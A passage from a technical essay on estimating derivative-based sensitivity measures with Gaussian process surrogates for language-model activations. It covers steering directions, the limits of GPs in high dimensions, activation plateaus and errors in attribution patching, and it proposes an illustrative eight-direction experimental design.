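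A network's output has a slope along each residual-stream coordinate, but the choice of axes is largely arbitrary and affects the DGSMs. Suppose an output has slope 1 along the first axis of a two-dimensional activation and slope 0 along the second. The DGSMs are then 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both 0.5, although the function is the same.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one corresponds to a single recognisable concept. The dictionary has more directions than the activation has coordinates, so the directions overlap, and raising one feature's weight also moves the activation along others.

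Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations in the middle of a small language model along such features and measured the change in next-token probabilities, averaged over about two million tokens. All the features had a larger effect than directions drawn uniformly at random, but this is a weak comparison because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore also used the difference between two random points drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Some autoencoders' features had a larger effect than this second baseline, and others had a smaller one. Features from autoencoders that use fewer directions per activation had larger effects, so a feature's slope depends partly on which autoencoder it came from.

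The last candidate is the most practical for a GP. One picks a few directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ at one layer and replaces the activation $h$ by

$$h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i.$$

The inputs are the strengths $a_i$. They can be set independently, but the directions $v_i$ may still overlap. For example, a network might respond only to $v_1$, with slope 1, while $v_2$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $v_1$. Then $v_2$ gets a slope of 0.8 and a DGSM of 0.64 solely because it overlaps with $v_1$.

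Others have already used this kind of input for Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate to choose each run in a search for the highest output. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best combination of a few steering directions. For reasoning tasks, these were five directions for personality traits such as openness. Performance improved by 8.2% on average over nine tasks and three models. *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (2025) fits a GP with a squared exponential kernel to edits of a few selected neurons, starting from ten random settings. So fitting a GP to a handful of edits is feasible. But a surrogate that can guide an optimiser towards good settings may not have the accurate slopes over the whole range that a DGSM needs.

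### How many inputs a GP can handle

Belakaria and colleagues tested functions with 2 to 20 inputs. Marrel and Iooss (2026), in *Active subspace embedding for parsimonious gaussian process surrogates*, describe industrial studies with 10 to 100 inputs and 100 to 1,000 runs. They say their method of estimating a GP's parameters has been reliable up to about 20 inputs. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, far more than the number of inputs in any of these studies.

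Random points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart. For two random points in a cube with sides of length 1, the squared distance has mean $d/6$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{7d/180}$. The standard deviation of the distance is therefore about 21% of its mean with eight inputs, 13% with 20, and 0.9% with 4,096. With that many inputs, the nearest of 1,000 random points is typically only 3% closer than the average one. *Gaussian processes with built-in dimensionality reduction* (Tripathy, Bilionis and Gonzalez, 2016) gives this as the reason why standard GPs fail with many inputs, because GP kernels measure similarity by distance.

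Slope estimates then have the same problem as with the 784-pixel image earlier. Under the squared exponential kernel, two random points with 4,096 coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 only if the length-scale is about 22 times each coordinate's range, which makes the GP almost linear. With much shorter length-scales, the slope at nearly every point keeps its prior mean of zero and its prior variance.

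Fitting the length-scales can also fail without warning. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, drew a function of 1,000 inputs from a GP with a Matérn-5/2 kernel and a length-scale of 0.5. They then tried to recover the length-scale from ten random points, starting at 0.69, the default in a common software library. After 500 steps of maximum-likelihood fitting, the estimate had not moved, because the slope of the log-probability with respect to the length-scale was practically zero. With a prior variance of 1, the full-posterior estimate would put every DGSM near 3.5 because of the software's default setting, while the expected value is 6.7. All the inputs would be tied.

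Recent work avoids this problem by making the length-scales grow with the square root of the number of inputs. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) builds this growth into the prior, while *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) builds it into the starting values for the fit. With these changes, ordinary GPs do very well at optimisation with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

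This success does not carry over to estimating slopes. Papenmeier and colleagues found evidence that good results with around 1,000 inputs come from searching near the best points so far, not from an accurate surrogate. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) mapped the inputs onto a sphere and then used only a linear model, which matched the best methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 inputs. They point out that about as many runs as inputs are not enough to fit a linear approximation around a single point, which takes 4,097 runs for 4,096 coordinates. A purely linear surrogate also has the same slope everywhere, so its DGSMs are squared regression coefficients.

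### Reducing the number first

Marrel and Iooss reduce the number of inputs in four steps:

1. Test each input separately for statistical dependence on the output, and keep about 20.
2. Fit a GP to these inputs, with a noise term that absorbs the effect of the ones left out, and compute the gradient matrix from it.
3. Fit further GPs to the leading eigenvectors, adding one at a time until accuracy on held-out runs stops improving.
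4. Keep the last GP and check its predictions and error bars.

They tried this on the reactor simulation mentioned earlier, which has 27 inputs. They fitted the GPs to 700 runs and tested them on 300. In the table, $Q^2$ is the share of the held-out variance that the surrogate explains. The interval error is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals.

| Surrogate | Dimensions | $Q^2$ | Interval error |
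|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 27 | 0.936 | 0.062 |
| Inputs that passed the dependence test | 10 | 0.929 | 0.087 |
| Leading eigenvectors | 6 | 0.934 | 0.047 |

In Marrel and Iooss's tests, the plug-in estimate of the gradient matrix was more robust than the full-posterior estimate, which was hardly more accurate. This is some evidence for using the simpler plug-in estimate, at least with hundreds of runs.

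The first step can discard exactly what one is looking for. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \cos\left(2\pi(x_1 + x_2)\right),$$

with both inputs uniform on [0, 1]. Whatever the value of $x_1$, the output has the same distribution, so $x_1$ by itself is independent of the output. The same holds for $x_2$. Yet each input has a total Sobol index of 1 and a DGSM of 19.7. A test at the 10% level keeps each of them only about one time in ten, however many runs there are. Tripathy and colleagues add that removing variables one by one works only when there are not too many and they are more or less uncorrelated, and activations meet neither condition.

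Tripathy and colleagues' method skips the screening. It treats the projection onto a few directions as a kernel parameter and estimates it together with the length-scales. It needs no gradients and can work with noisy outputs. On a problem with 100 inputs, it found the same active subspace as the gradient-based method. But a single direction in 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 free parameters, far more than a few hundred runs can determine without further assumptions.

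There are other ways to pick directions in a network. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, but the output may depend on a direction with little variance. Labelled prompts can be used to find directions that predict a concept, but the network may not use those directions. Exact gradients give the directions the output responds to, but they also give the ranking, so a GP adds little.

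The GP ranks only the directions it is given, however they were chosen. If gradients are available, one can measure how much these directions miss by computing the share of the squared gradient that lies in their span. Eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would contain 0.2% of it on average. A share of a few per cent would therefore be far better than chance but would still miss nearly all of the output's sensitivity.

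### Which activations to average over

A DGSM needs an input distribution, and for activations a uniform distribution over the observed ranges is misleading. It covers a box whose sides run from the smallest to the largest value of each strength in real activations. If the real values filled a ball that just touched the sides of the box, the ball would take up 79% of the box with two strengths but only 1.6% with eight. With eight, nearly all of the average would come from combinations that the network never produces.

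Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a general version of this. Repeatedly exchanging single coordinates between real activations will produce some points outside the real distribution, unless that distribution fills a box aligned with the axes. They also found such shifts in practice with three common methods, including adding a mean difference.

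Moving activations outside their real distribution can be harmless if later layers ignore the change. Grant and colleagues give a small example where it is not harmless. Their network has three hidden units, and its output is positive for class A and zero for class B. Adding the mean difference between the classes to the example's two class B activations makes both outputs positive, so the steering seems to work. One of these outputs comes from a unit that class A also uses, but the other comes entirely from a unit that no real activation of either class turns on.

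If the added vector is scaled by a strength between 0 and 1, the output in the first case rises with slope 0.25 throughout, so the DGSM is 0.0625. In the second case, the output is zero until the strength reaches two-thirds and then rises with slope 1.5, so the DGSM is 0.75. A ranking by DGSM would therefore place the effect that never occurs naturally above the real one, with a score 12 times as high.

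Sampling the weights of sparse-autoencoder features may not avoid this problem, even though the features come from real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether weighted combinations of these features behave like real activations. They started from a real activation at an early layer, moved it towards a target in 100 small steps, and noted the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. The last column gives the distance between the distribution of these steps and the distribution for real targets, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

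| Target | Average step of fastest change | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| Random features, matched for how often they are active | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Features also matched for the angles between them | 43.5 | 0.11 |

The features carry some of the relevant structure, but an arbitrary combination of them is not a realistic activation. Matching the angles brought the results much closer to those for real targets. In a second test, Giglemiani and colleagues started from the synthetic activations and moved towards random points. The final layer began to change sooner than when they started from real activations, even when the angles matched. Averaging slopes over synthetic activations therefore probably overstates the network's sensitivity to small changes.

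It is safer to start from real activations and shift them by amounts that resemble real differences. Lambert and colleagues needed a penalty to avoid impossible soil inputs, but with a network one can record many activations and choose only among shifts derived from them. The strengths of these shifts are then correlated, so the usual bound on the total Sobol index no longer applies.

### A design with eight steering strengths

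The design below is a proposal for testing a GP ranking against exact gradients, not a reported experiment, and its numbers are illustrative.

The output should vary smoothly with the strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model that computes the score of each token as a linear function of the activation. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and the position of the peak depends on the prompt. The difference between two log-probabilities is simpler. If tokens A and B have weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$, and $b$ is the next-token probability, then

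$$\log b(A) - \log b(B) = (w_A - w_B)^{\top}\Big(h + \sum_i a_i v_i\Big),$$

which is linear in every strength. In a real network the later layers bend this line, but the difference still avoids the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1. When A and B are the only possible answers, a probability of 0.99 responds 25 times less to a small change in this difference than a probability of 0.5 does, so its squared slope is about 640 times smaller. Scores that count right and wrong answers are worse, because they jump. Han and colleagues penalise every answer that flips from correct to incorrect, which suits a search but has no useful slope.

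The procedure is then as follows:

1. **Directions.** Choose eight directions at one layer, for example six that might matter and two controls. Each control is the difference between two random real activations. Check how much the directions overlap.
2. **Ranges.** Record activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Take half the difference between two random ones and fit it as a combination of the eight directions. The eight coefficients form one setting. Repeat this 10,000 times to get a pool of settings, and divide each strength by its standard deviation in the pool to put them on a common scale. Adding such a shift makes the spread of activations along the chosen directions about 22% wider than normal.
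3. **Output.** For each run, add the shift to the activations for 100 randomly drawn prompts and average the log-probability difference between two answers.
4. **Runs.** Start with 40 settings spread over the pool, then let an acquisition function choose 80 more from it. This follows the budget of $5d$ plus $10d$ runs that Lambert and colleagues used.
5. **Fit.** Fit a GP with a Matérn-5/2 kernel and a noise term. Compute the DGSMs over the pool, with sample paths to show which ranks are uncertain.
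6. **Accuracy.** Measure $Q^2$ on 40 further settings from the pool.
7. **Comparison.** Compute the same DGSMs from exact gradients, and measure the effect of larger changes along each direction.

The noise in step 3 comes from the choice of prompts. If the log-probability difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.4. Rerunning a few settings with new prompts would check this figure. Noise also limits the $Q^2$ that even a perfect surrogate can reach. The limit is 0.98 if the true output varies between settings with a standard deviation of 3, but only 0.61 if that standard deviation is 0.5, in which case each run needs more prompts. Using the same 100 prompts every time would remove the noise, but the ranking would then apply only to those prompts.

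A high $Q^2$ is necessary but does not guarantee accurate slopes. In the earlier sine example, a surrogate that left out the ripple would have a $Q^2$ of 0.94 but miss 95% of the sum of the two DGSMs.

The GP models the output averaged over prompts, so its slopes should be compared with exact gradients that are also averaged over prompts. If a direction raises the output on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, the GP's DGSM is zero, while averaging the squared slope of each prompt gives a large value. To match the GP, one averages the gradients over prompts at each setting before squaring. Multiplying the averages from two halves of the prompts, instead of squaring one average, avoids the noise bias described earlier. The per-prompt version should also be reported, because a direction whose effect changes sign between prompts may be important. Grant and colleagues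 recommend testing interventions in different contexts, since a change that seems harmless in one can alter the behaviour in another.

For the larger changes, one can move a single strength from its 10th to its 90th percentile, or replace the activation's component along a direction by its average value. How the three rankings compare shows where a problem lies:

| GP and exact gradients | GP and larger changes | Likely explanation |
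|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The output is smooth enough for slopes to predict larger effects |
| Agree | Disagree | The GP works, but slopes are a poor guide to larger effects |
| Disagree | Agree | The GP has smoothed away rapid changes that matter little over larger steps |
| Disagree | Disagree | The GP has too few runs, too much noise or the wrong kernel |

The runs in this design take 16,000 forward passes. If a gradient takes as long as five passes, the same computation would give 3,200 exact gradients, so a GP that only agreed with them would not be justified. Only the result in the third row would favour a GP. That result is plausible because networks have stable regions where small shifts barely change the output.

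## Sharp transitions and the smoothness assumption

Using a GP with a smooth kernel assumes that the function's slope changes gradually. A network's output can have kinks, where the slope jumps, but these cause few problems for a DGSM. It can also have steep steps, where the output changes a lot over a short distance, which make the DGSM large and hard to estimate. If the output itself jumps, the DGSM is infinite.

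### Kinks, steep steps and jumps

Kinks come from activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so it has a slope everywhere except on the borders between the pieces. Those borders have zero probability under a continuous input distribution, and the slopes on both sides are finite. The DGSM is therefore finite, and the bound on the total Sobol index still holds. A GP with a smooth kernel rounds off each kink, so its slopes are wrong near the kink but can be right elsewhere.

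Kinks invalidate the second-derivative bound on the interaction between two inputs. The function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has an interaction, because raising $x_1$ has no effect until $x_2$ is large enough. But its mixed second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the measure, which averages the square of that derivative, is also zero. The bound doesn't apply because it requires a first derivative without jumps.

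For a steep step, take one input that is uniform on [0, 1] and the sigmoid

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - 1/2)}},$$

which climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 around the centre of the range. A larger $k$ makes it steeper. The slope is $kf(1-f)$, so changing the variable from $x$ to $f$ gives

$$\nu = \int_0^1 f'(x)^2\,dx = k\int f(1-f)\,df \approx \frac{k}{6}.$$

| Steepness $k$ | Distance over which $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | DGSM | Variance | Upper bound on the total index |
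|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.7 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 16.7 | 0.24 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0044 | 167 | 0.249 | 68 |

Making the step ten times steeper makes its DGSM ten times as large, although the output still goes from 0 to 1 and its variance never exceeds 1/4. Suppose a second input adds $4x_2$ to the output. The second input contributes a variance of 1.33, compared with 0.24 from the step at $k = 100$. But the step ranks first by DGSM, with 16.7 compared with 16 for the second input.

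Backpropagation can still estimate the exact DGSM of a steep step. By the earlier standard-error formula, with $\kappa$ about $0.26k$, a standard error of 10% requires about 2,500 gradients at $k = 100$ and 26,000 at $k = 1{,}000$. A GP, however, can't resolve a step much narrower than the gap between its runs. If the runs are 0.1 apart and the fitted curve rises linearly between the two runs on either side of the step, the plug-in DGSM is about 10 for both values of $k$.

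A true jump occurs when the output is a discrete result, such as which token has the highest score or whether an answer passes a test. The DGSM is then infinite, because the jump is the limit of ever steeper sigmoids whose DGSMs grow without limit. Averaging sampled slopes gives zero instead, as with the earlier step function. A GP gives a finite value. If its mean climbs from 0 to 1 within a distance $w$, the plug-in DGSM is at least $1/w$, and $w$ depends on the length-scale and the spacing of the runs.

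### Surrogate slopes for functions with jumps

Agent-based models simulate many people who each make discrete choices, so their outputs jump. Researchers still fit smooth GPs to such models and compute active subspaces from the GPs. Wycoff (2023), in *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions*, worked out what these calculations estimate.

The simplest case is a step from 0 to 1 and a surrogate that interpolates linearly between $n$ evenly spaced runs. Only the segment that crosses the step has a nonzero slope. It rises by 1 over a distance of $1/(n-1)$, so its slope is $n-1$, and the DGSM is also $n-1$. The estimate therefore grows without limit as runs are added, roughly doubling each time $n$ doubles.

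To study the general case, Wycoff replaces the gradient at each point with the slope of a linear regression on all points within a radius $r$. For a smooth function, this slope approaches the gradient as $r$ shrinks. For a jump of height $c$ along a single uniform input, the average squared slope is

$$\frac{3c^2}{5r},$$

which grows without limit. Multiplying by $r$ gives a finite limit in which each jump counts in proportion to its squared height and to the density of the input distribution where it occurs. But the same multiplication shrinks the contribution of all smooth variation to zero. With enough runs, a surrogate's active subspace therefore contains only the directions in which the function jumps.

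Wycoff shows the effect with the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{1}[x_1 \ge 0.5] + 6(x_2 - 0.5)^2,$$

where the first term is 1 if $x_1$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and both inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. With up to 30 random runs, the DGSMs from a GP consistently put the smooth input $x_2$ first. With 40 or more, they put $x_1$ first. The exact DGSM of $x_2$ is 12, and the estimate for $x_1$ overtakes it as the runs get closer together. So the number of runs, which usually depends on the budget, determines the ranking.

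The choice of kernel also matters. Wycoff fitted GPs to two smooth functions and two with jumps, each varying along only one direction, using three, five or seven inputs and 50 to 200 runs. The squared exponential and Matérn-5/2 kernels gave more accurate estimates of that direction for the smooth functions, and the rougher Matérn-3/2 did best for the functions with jumps.

An application to refugee movements suggests that directions from a smooth surrogate can be useful even for a function that jumps. Wycoff studied seven parameters of the simulator Flee, whose output was the error in the number of displaced people it predicts for a real crisis. He ran it at 500 random settings for each of six crises, fitted a Matérn-3/2 GP, and projected the settings onto the leading eigenvectors. Predicting the output from the five nearest settings was then more accurate than without the projection in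 every crisis except that of the Central African Republic. In four crises the squared error fell by a factor of about ten. It was also lower than with a method that finds directions without using slopes. These results support using the directions, but they don't show how a parameter with a smooth effect ranks against one that causes jumps.

### Stable regions in language models

A language model's next-token probabilities are continuous functions of its activations, so they do not jump, but they can change very steeply. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, rotated activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions. When they started from a real activation, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it changed immediately when they started from a random one.

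Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what happens between two real activations. They used pairs of prompts and took the activation of the last token after the first layer, $A$ for one prompt and $B$ for the other. They then ran the remaining layers on the first prompt with $A$ replaced by

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved from its original value.

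The shape of the curve depended on the prompts. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the curve was flat at both ends and rose sharply in between. For two prompts about a cloud of mist and a cloud of dust rising from an old book, it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream divides into stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. In larger models of the Qwen2 family, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller.

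They then repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight lines. The steepest part of the curve became steeper with training and with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This steepening levelled off earlier in a one-billion-parameter model than in a seven-billion-parameter one. Other model families gave similar results, except for Gemma. If the trend continues, a GP fitted to a larger model would need more closely spaced runs to resolve the same transition.

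Stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Janiak and colleagues typically saw a single boundary between two dissimilar prompts, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. A gate is a unit that scales another unit's value, and a change of sign corresponds roughly to crossing a kink. This helps a surrogate, because most of the kinks hardly affect the output and it only needs to resolve the boundary.

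Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, examined the boundaries between plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus were flatter and the boundaries sharper when more layers separated the changed activation from the measurement. Fixing the outputs of the MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, along the path removed the plateaus altogether, while fixing the outputs of the attention blocks made little difference. At the boundary, the MLP blocks' own slopes peaked and their neurons switched on or off at a higher rate. A steep step can thus arise from many small bends that line up, as each layer sharpens the previous layer's output. For a GP on activations, shifting the activations at a later layer is therefore likely to give a smoother function.

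More recent models show the same structure. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters around circles of constant length and measured how fast the output of a block of layers moved in response. The speed usually peaked between two real activations, but not between two synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The height of the peak alone separated real pairs from synthetic ones almost perfectly. Running the network on synthetic activations would therefore make it seem smoother than it is between real ones.

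Finlayson and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by moving each activation to the slowest point beyond the boundary, so the steering strength varied from token to token. On web text, 6.6% of the next tokens were still in another script, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement is evidence that the boundary's position affects what the model writes.

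### Which directions leave a plateau first

The way networks store information may explain plateaus. If a network represents more features than its activations have coordinates, the features' directions overlap, and each active feature adds a little noise along the others. This interference requires some form of error correction that removes small, scattered changes but preserves a real change along a single feature. If so, a shift along a feature's direction should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long shift along a mixture of features.

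Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in June 2026. They used norm-matched perturbations, which rotate an activation $a$ by an angle $\theta$ towards a unit vector $u$ at right angles to it while keeping its length:

$$a(\theta) = \cos(\theta)\,a + \sin(\theta)\,\|a\|\,u.$$

They applied the rotation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change in the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest change that both directions could reach on their own.

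Next, they measured the angle for mixtures of the two directions. Dividing each direction's share of the shift by the shift that breaks the plateau along that direction alone gives two numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The mixtures that just break the plateau should then lie on the curve

$$s_1^p + s_2^p = 1.$$

With $p = 2$ the curve is a circle, and only the total length of the rescaled shift matters. With a larger $p$ the curve bulges outwards, so a shift that mixes the two directions must be longer to reach it than a shift along either direction alone. For an even mixture, the shift must be longer by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$, which the last column gives as a percentage.

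| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference between prompts with and without a concept) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | Under 1% |
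| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | Under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | Under 1% |

The candidate features stand out from the controls, and the result for contrastive directions held in five other models. Gradually turning contrastive directions towards random ones lowered $p$ to about 2. The effect is small, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their candidates only approximate the model's true features, which would lower $p$. In a small artificial network with known features, they found $p$ between 3 and 3.4. They acknowledge that plateaus could reflect other learned robustness, and that a high $p$ alone does not make a direction a feature.

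The gradient matrix cannot represent this pattern, because the DGSM of a direction, $v^{\top}Cv$, corresponds to $p = 2$. If two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors with the same DGSM, every mixture of them has that DGSM too. DGSMs therefore cannot show whether a network responds more readily to each of two features than to any mixture of them.

Earlier work on GPT-2 shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Heimersheim and Mendel found that shifts towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than shifts towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim then pointed out that moving towards another activation also removes part of the original one, which itself has a strong effect. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and random activations gave nearly the same result. Heimersheim has since noted on the original post that he is less confident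 in the finding. The 2026 study avoids the problem by keeping only the part of each direction perpendicular to the original activation.

Lee and Heimersheim's results also depend on how far they moved the activations. They shifted activations towards reconstructions from several sparse autoencoders. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, the model's predictions changed little up to a distance of about 50 and then changed rapidly. For comparison, two real activations are about 82 apart. Among these autoencoders, the effect of using fewer features per activation reversed between short and long distances.

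### Small slopes with large effects

On a plateau, the slope along a direction can be close to zero even though a larger move in that direction changes the answer. Consider two steering strengths and the output

$$f(a_1, a_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(a_1 - 0.6)}} + 0.1a_2.$$

At the real activation, where both strengths are zero, the slope along $a_2$ is about 800 times the slope along $a_1$. But raising $a_1$ to 1 increases the output by 1.0, while raising $a_2$ to 1 increases it by only 0.1, so ranking the two strengths by slope gives the opposite order from ranking them by the effects of these larger changes.

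A DGSM can rank either $a_1$ or $a_2$ higher, depending on the input distribution. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 0.2, every setting lies on the plateau, and the DGSM of $a_2$ is about 1,800 times that of $a_1$. If they range from 0 to 1, the average includes the boundary, and the DGSM of $a_1$ is 333 times that of $a_2$. If real activations lie on plateaus, averaging exact gradients over unmodified activations mostly samples those plateaus. Learning about larger changes requires averaging over shifts long enough to cross a boundary.

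Researchers who study individual network components often have to choose between the two kinds of influence. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, swap in a component's activation from a contrasting prompt, and record the change in the output. Attribution patching approximates this change with the gradient:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)^{\top}\delta,$$

where $M$ is the output, $a$ is the original activation and $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations. A backward pass gives the estimates for all components at once, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each. If $M$ is smooth, the largest part of the error is usually $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives.

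Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error with a correction that divides the change into five steps and uses first and second derivatives at each step.

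| Model | Task | Gradient at the start | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Choosing the right name | 18.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing the right name | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Completing a fact | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Completing a fact | 60.8 | 56.9 |

On the name task, the output curves gently enough for a few steps to correct most of the error, but the same correction hardly helps on the factual task. With enough steps the sum should approach the true effect, so the error remaining on the factual task may come from transitions too narrow for five steps to resolve, though a mismatch between the two calculations could also explain it.

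The errors affect rankings too. In GPT-2, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) ranks 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by its gradient, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. Even so, attribution patching identified 95% of the 20 heads that matter most for this task. Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from the layers after the component. Correcting for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function made the estimates far worse.

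Saturation is a common cause of misleading gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which moving an input from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.993, although the slope at 1 is only 0.034. Attention weights, which set how much one token draws on another, have the same problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. A weight of 0.001 changes by about 0.001 per unit of score at first, but reaches 0.5 if the score rises by 6.9.

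The usefulness of gradient estimates may depend on the layer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with reworded versions in the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. Swapping the last token's activation at layer 54 changed the margin between the correct answer and its closest rival by 0.90 on average. The gradient estimate of this change was off by 0.18, and averaging gradients along the path between the two activations reduced the error to 0.13. At layer 32, a gradient estimate was worse than the original question's margin alone at predicting which rewordings would lead to wrong answers. The two tests measure different things, but their results fit Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that boundaries sharpen with each additional layer.

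Errors in gradient estimates may also be predictable. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, and that their errors recur with the same sign from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts does not remove them. Measuring each component's typical error by swapping in activations on a few prompts, then correcting for it, reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. This suggests that a GP could model only the difference between finite effects and gradient estimates, instead of learning the whole function.

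### Coarse slopes

A GP fitted to widely spaced runs can't follow a steep step, so it estimates something like an average slope over the distance between runs. For anyone interested in larger input changes, this average could be more useful than the exact slope, which would make the GP's smoothness an advantage.

Wycoff's function with one jump and one smooth input is a good test. The jump in $x_1$ contributes a variance of 0.25 and the smooth term in $x_2$ contributes 0.20, so $x_1$ should rank slightly above $x_2$. The GP gave this order with 40 or more runs but not with 30 or fewer, so spacing the runs more widely made the ranking worse here. Adding runs doesn't solve the problem either, because the estimate for $x_1$ keeps growing and would eventually exceed that of any smooth input.

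The problem is that nobody chooses the distance over which a GP averages. In elementary effects, the distance is an explicit step size $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is at most half the range, a share $\Delta/(1-\Delta)$ of the possible starting points lies within $\Delta$ below the jump. Each of these gives an effect of $1/\Delta$, so the average squared effect of $x_1$ is $1/[\Delta(1-\Delta)]$. For $x_2$ it is $12(1-\Delta)^2$.

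| Step $\Delta$ | $x_1$ (jump) | $x_2$ (smooth) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 11.8 |
| Approaching zero | Infinite | 12 |

With a step of half the range, the ratio between the inputs is 1.33, close to the ratio of their variances, 1.25. The order of the inputs reverses at a step of 0.2 and reverses back at 0.1. Choosing a step gives a well-defined answer that does not change with the number of runs, though no step is right for every purpose.

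A GP can also estimate these effects, using the posterior mean and variance of $f(x + \Delta) - f(x)$ instead of the slope's. This does not require a derivative, so it works even with a Laplace kernel. If the network runs quickly, though, one can compute the differences directly. With eight steering strengths, each starting point takes nine runs, and the only error comes from the choice of starting points and prompts.

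A GP is easier to justify when the output is an average over many prompts that each jump at a different place. Suppose each answer switches from fail to pass at some steering strength between 0 and 1, and these switching points are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The pass rate then rises smoothly, with a DGSM of about 1.4, although backpropagation through any single verdict still gives zero. A GP fitted to pass rates can recover this smooth curve, and the width of the rise reflects how much the prompts differ, not how far apart the runs are. As with other sampled outputs, the GP needs a noise term and many prompts per run.

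## Uneven variation and the stationarity assumption

A boundary can cause errors even when the runs are close enough together to resolve it. A stationary kernel assumes that the function is about equally steep everywhere, so runs near the boundary also affect the GP's slopes on the flat parts, and runs on the flat parts affect its slopes at the boundary.

### One slope variance for the whole range

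For one input, write a stationary kernel as $k(x, x') = \kappa(x - x')$. The earlier formula for the covariance between two slopes, taken at a single point, gives the prior variance of the slope there:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(f'(x)\right) = -\kappa''(0).$$

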